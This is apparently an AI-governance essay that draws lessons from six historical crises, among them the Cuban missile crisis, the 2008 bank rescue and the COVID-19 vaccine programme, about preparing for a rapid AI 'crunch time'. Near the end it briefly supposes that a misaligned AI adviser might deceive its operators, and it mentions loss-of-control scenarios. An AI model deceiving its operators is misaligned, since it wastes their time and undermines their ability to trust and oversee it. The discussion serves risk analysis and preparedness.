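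On 27 October, American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. Its captain thought that war might have started, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of firing. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) claims that any other submarine in those waters would have launched its torpedo. No one can know this, since crew members gave different accounts of how close they came to firing.

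### A banking panic, a pandemic and a vaccine

The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, and President Bush signed a $700 billion rescue law 18 days later. In the meantime, the government kept the financial system going with much older powers that didn't require a new vote in Congress. On 16 September, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend up to $85 billion to AIG, a giant insurer, under a provision that Congress had passed in 1932. Three days later, the Treasury guaranteed money-market funds using a reserve that Congress had created in 1934 to stabilise the dollar.

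The Treasury sent Congress a three-page proposal for a bank rescue law on 20 September 2008. The House of Representatives rejected a longer version on 29 September, share prices fell sharply, and the House passed a revised bill on 3 October. Two Treasury officials had written an emergency plan five months earlier, after the investment bank Bear Stearns came close to failing. It recommended buying bad assets from banks and listed putting money directly into banks as an alternative. Congress passed the law mainly so that the Treasury could buy bad assets, but its wording was broad, and within two weeks the Treasury was using it to put money directly into banks.

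The World Health Organization (WHO) learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 and called the COVID-19 outbreak a pandemic 71 days later, on 11 March 2020. Scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January, and a Berlin laboratory had a test within days. The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January, 30 days after learning of the cluster. Most Western governments did little to restrict daily life until March, and Italy did not lock down the whole country until 9 March.

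Preparation made a difference to testing. After an outbreak of MERS, a related disease, in 2015, South Korea changed its law so that regulators could approve tests quickly in an emergency. They approved the first commercial test for the new virus on 4 February 2020. In the United States, health authorities sent out faulty kits that month, and regulators waited until 29 February to let laboratories use their own tests before approval.

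Before COVID-19, Britain had prepared for an influenza pandemic, which topped the government's risk register from 2008 to 2020 (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*). The plans did not anticipate a virus that spreads through people without symptoms.

The American vaccine programme, Operation Warp Speed, began on 15 May 2020, and regulators authorised the first vaccine on 11 December, 210 days later. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) says a vaccine usually takes five to ten years. It credits the speed partly to giving existing agencies new tasks instead of creating a new agency, and to the agencies' broad discretion. The government also paid companies to start manufacturing before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked.

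The underlying research was much older. In 1990 scientists got mice to make a protein by injecting them with messenger RNA, and by 2005 they had found a way to stop RNA from provoking harmful inflammation. Work on related coronaviruses after 2003 showed them which part of the virus to copy. Moderna could therefore settle its vaccine's design by 13 January 2020, two days after the genome came out. Nearly all of the next eleven months went on testing and manufacture.

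Some institutions moved more slowly than they could have. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions reports that the US drug regulator's schedules delayed the vaccine rollout. Pfizer applied for authorisation on 20 November, and the regulator's advisers met on 10 December. The government had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of the year, but fewer than three million had received a dose by then.

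### What the cases have in common

| Case | Length | Main tools, and when work on them began | When leaders recognised the danger | Whether leaders gained time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July Crisis, 1914 | 37 days | Mobilisation plans, rewritten every year | Most governments after 25 days | No |
| Battle of Britain, 1940 | 16 weeks | Radar and control rooms, from 1935 | About five years before | Yes, before the battle |
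| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | 13 days | Spy planes, from the mid-1950s | About a month after the missiles arrived | Yes, by secrecy and a blockade |
| Lehman to the rescue law, 2008 | 18 days | Emergency powers, from 1932; Treasury plan, from April 2008 | At once, after a year of warnings | Yes, by loans and guarantees |
| First weeks of COVID-19, 2020 | 71 days | Influenza plans; in South Korea, a testing law, from 2015 | WHO after 30 days, many governments after 60 | In a few countries |
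| US vaccine programme, 2020 | 210 days | Messenger RNA research, from 1990 | Before the programme began | No, but it shortened the wait |

As with crunch time, the length of a past crisis depends on which events mark its start and end. The July Crisis lasted 37 days counting from the assassination, but 12 counting from the ultimatum. The Cuban crisis lasted about seven weeks rather than 13 days if it began when the missiles arrived in Cuba, and Kennedy didn't know about them for most of that time.

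In all six cases, the tools that mattered most existed in some form before the crisis began. Developing them had taken from five months, for the Treasury's plan, to thirty years, for messenger RNA. During the crisis, people adapted these tools and made many more of them, but nobody invented an important one from scratch.

Having a plan did not always help. Moltke's staff had spent a year on a deployment plan that they could not change in a day, and the British influenza plans were based on a wrong assumption about how the next virus would spread. The tools that worked best had several possible uses. A laboratory that makes messenger RNA can switch to another virus by changing the sequence, and the Treasury could use the same law to buy bad assets or shares in banks. This supports Mengesha and colleagues' advice that governments should build abilities that would help in many scenarios, because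 any single scenario is unlikely to happen as predicted.

People were slow to recognise three of the crises, for different reasons. In 1914, Austria and Germany concealed their intentions. In 1962, experts had judged the true explanation unlikely. In early 2020, most of the information was public, but governments did not act on it. The British air defences and the vaccine benefited from people who had recognised a general danger years earlier without knowing when it would arrive.

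Leaders who gained time did so by taking temporary steps that left later choices open. The blockade did not commit Kennedy to an attack, and the loan to AIG did not commit Congress to anything. In 1914, waiting was dangerous because a country that mobilised a few days after its neighbour expected to lose the first battles. An AI company that pauses similarly risks losing its lead.

### A century in a decade

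In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine the inventions, ideas and political changes of 1925 to 2025 all happening in the ten years after 1925. Astronauts would land on the moon in mid-1929. The Manhattan Project would start in October 1926, and the United States would drop its first atomic bomb three months later. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and the Soviet naval officer Vasili Arkhipov would have less than an hour to talk his submarine's captain out of launching a nuclear torpedo.

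MacAskill and Moorhouse think technology would speed up much more than people or institutions would. They compare this to a century of technological change at its normal pace during which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would understand less of what was going on and would still have to make decisions.

The other cases show which steps would cause trouble if events moved ten times faster. Congress would have had 43 hours between Lehman's bankruptcy and the rescue law. The Battle of Britain would have lasted 11 days, so a pilot who began the shortened two-week course on the first day would still have been training when it ended. The vaccine programme would have taken 21 days, the same as the gap between the first and second doses of Pfizer's vaccine.

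These figures are illustrations and don't show how likely such a decade is. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue for its likelihood separately, based on trends in AI research. They accept that superintelligent advisers might help people decide, but think that human brains and institutional schedules would still determine how fast decisions are made.

Robert Kennedy's remark is the closest thing here to direct evidence about the effects of haste, but he was only guessing at what he and his colleagues would have done if rushed. His guess is plausible, because most of them favoured an air strike on the first day.

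### What writers on AI have taken from past crises

In 2013, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of smarter-than-human AI, asked the researcher Jonah Sinick how well policy-makers had handled comparable dangers. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013) lists six features that would make a historical case informative:

- The threat arrives at a somewhat unpredictable time.
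- The world has very little experience with it.
- Solving it requires difficult global coordination.
- Preparing for it requires a lot of careful work in advance.
- Policy-makers have strong personal reasons to solve it.
- Failure would be a global disaster.

None of the six concerns how long people would have to respond, so MIRI's class overlaps only partly with short crises. Sinick concluded that climate change had too little in common with AI, mainly because he expected it to harm poor countries more than policy-makers. He found the 2008 crisis more relevant. The recession hurt a broad range of powerful people, yet they did not prevent it. Some ignored warnings about excessive borrowing, and no agency was responsible for some of the risks. He called this a "small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers will handle AI well. He thought the missile crisis also counted against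 policy-makers, even if the chance of nuclear war had been only 1%. MIRI said all these findings came from shallow investigations.

*Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* makes a similar argument. It points out that many governments wasted a month even though they had earlier epidemics to learn from, clear warnings and enough time to agree that there was a problem. It argues that slow takeoff is unlikely to be much safer than fast takeoff unless institutions improve. A critic replied that most institutions had acted within about two months, which would be soon enough if takeoff lasted years. Two months would be a third of the six months that Cotra thinks is the shortest window in which her plan could work. The critic also argued that people can try to stop dangerous AI from being built but cannot stop new diseases from appearing.

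Crises sometimes lead to better rules. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the think tank Chatham House, compares the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19 with the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack. It concludes that crises speed up the use of existing institutions but rarely create new ones. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, for example, governments could negotiate nuclear safety agreements partly because they already had an international agency in which to do it.

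According to Chatham House, reform is most likely when a crisis hurts all the major powers equally, its cause is clear, and the experts already have authority. An intelligence explosion might not hurt the major powers equally, because the country that led it could gain from it while others lost. Its cause might also be unclear if nobody outside one company could see what was happening.

A crisis can also provoke a strong response to the wrong danger. *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy* argues that after the September 2001 attacks, the American government rightly worried about larger attacks with chemical or biological weapons. The government then went to war over Iraqi weapons that did not exist. The post also notes that neither COVID-19 nor the 1918 influenza produced a comparable reaction, possibly because people respond differently to disease. If so, the government response to an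 AI incident may depend on whether it looks more like an attack or an accident.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to identify what governments would need in a crisis, rather than judge how past governments had behaved. For each of four threats (loss of control, concentration of power, and AI-enabled biological and cyber attacks), they set out to cover every combination of three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm. They then rated whether a government could use a given ability in time. In the vast majority of cases, it could not unless it had prepared in advance. Existing institutions could handle some of the biological and cyber scenarios but were much less able to handle loss of control, where a single scenario could require 12 of the 13 abilities rated.

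These results are preliminary. The team rated only 13 of the 65 abilities, with at most two ratings each, so the figures mostly reflect a few people's judgement. They are consistent with the historical cases, in which leaders relied on what they already had.

### How far the comparison holds

Useful tools existed beforehand in all six cases. Even in a random sample of six short crises, that result would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate of only about 61%. These six were not chosen at random. They are famous, and most became famous because they went badly or nearly did. A poorly chosen set of cases can distort planning. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of FEMA, the American disaster agency, which once based its list of necessary abilities on 15 planning scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism.

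Crises that people head off leave less of a record. The Claremont Review of Books notes that the nuclear close calls of autumn 1983 are much less well known than the missile crisis. A full list of the dangers that officials dealt with quietly might make leaders look more competent, but also luckier, since it would include more cases like the submarine's. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* finds that in both 1962 and 1983 someone involved showed better sense than the doctrine of the day required. That is encouraging, but if anyone had fired, we might not have the records to study.

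The pace of change is a more serious difference. COVID-19 infections doubled every few days in many cities in March 2020, but the doubling time did not keep shrinking, and it lengthened once people stayed at home. In Chan and colleagues' 17-month example, each of the nine doublings of software quality is quicker than the last. A two-month delay would span less than half a doubling at the start but roughly the last three at the end. A government as slow as most were in early 2020 would therefore do much more damage late in the 17 months than early in them.

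Leaders would also have AI labour. An AI system could have translated Khrushchev's letter in seconds and might have found the missile sites sooner if planes had photographed them. It could have drafted the rescue law overnight, but Congress would still have had to agree to it. It would have saved at most two days on the design of Moderna's vaccine. The longest delays came from training, testing, manufacture and persuasion. If AI could also shorten those, past crises would be a poor guide to how long they would take.

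But unlike radar, a misaligned AI adviser might try to deceive its operators, so people would spend some of the saved time checking its advice. One reader of the pandemic post expected AI risk to become a partisan issue, so that dangerous AI would find human allies who would obstruct any effective response.

People often fix what went wrong in a crisis after it ends. Washington and Moscow set up a direct line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and South Korea changed its testing law after MERS. If crunch time ends with AI that people cannot control, they may not get the chance to apply its lessons.

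The choice of reference class is also open to dispute. *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff* uses humanity's usual response to potential crises and deliberately sets the details aside, but the details distinguish the cases that went well from those that went badly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would probably choose a different class, such as the spread of electricity, because they expect the important decisions to be made over decades.

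The six past crises are mostly useful as evidence of what can happen. One case is enough to show that a careful plan can trap the people who made it, that officials can miss a danger for most of the time they have, or that a temporary measure can give people time to make a better decision. Six cases can't show how often any of these happens, so they don't support a numerical estimate of the chance that governments would cope with crunch time.

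The finding about lead times is better supported than the others because it draws on how the work is done as well as on the six cases. Training a pilot took weeks and testing a vaccine in trials took months, whoever was in charge. The cases therefore support starting slow jobs before the window opens and deciding in advance who may order a temporary halt, just as people at the Federal Reserve already knew in 2008 who could approve an emergency loan.
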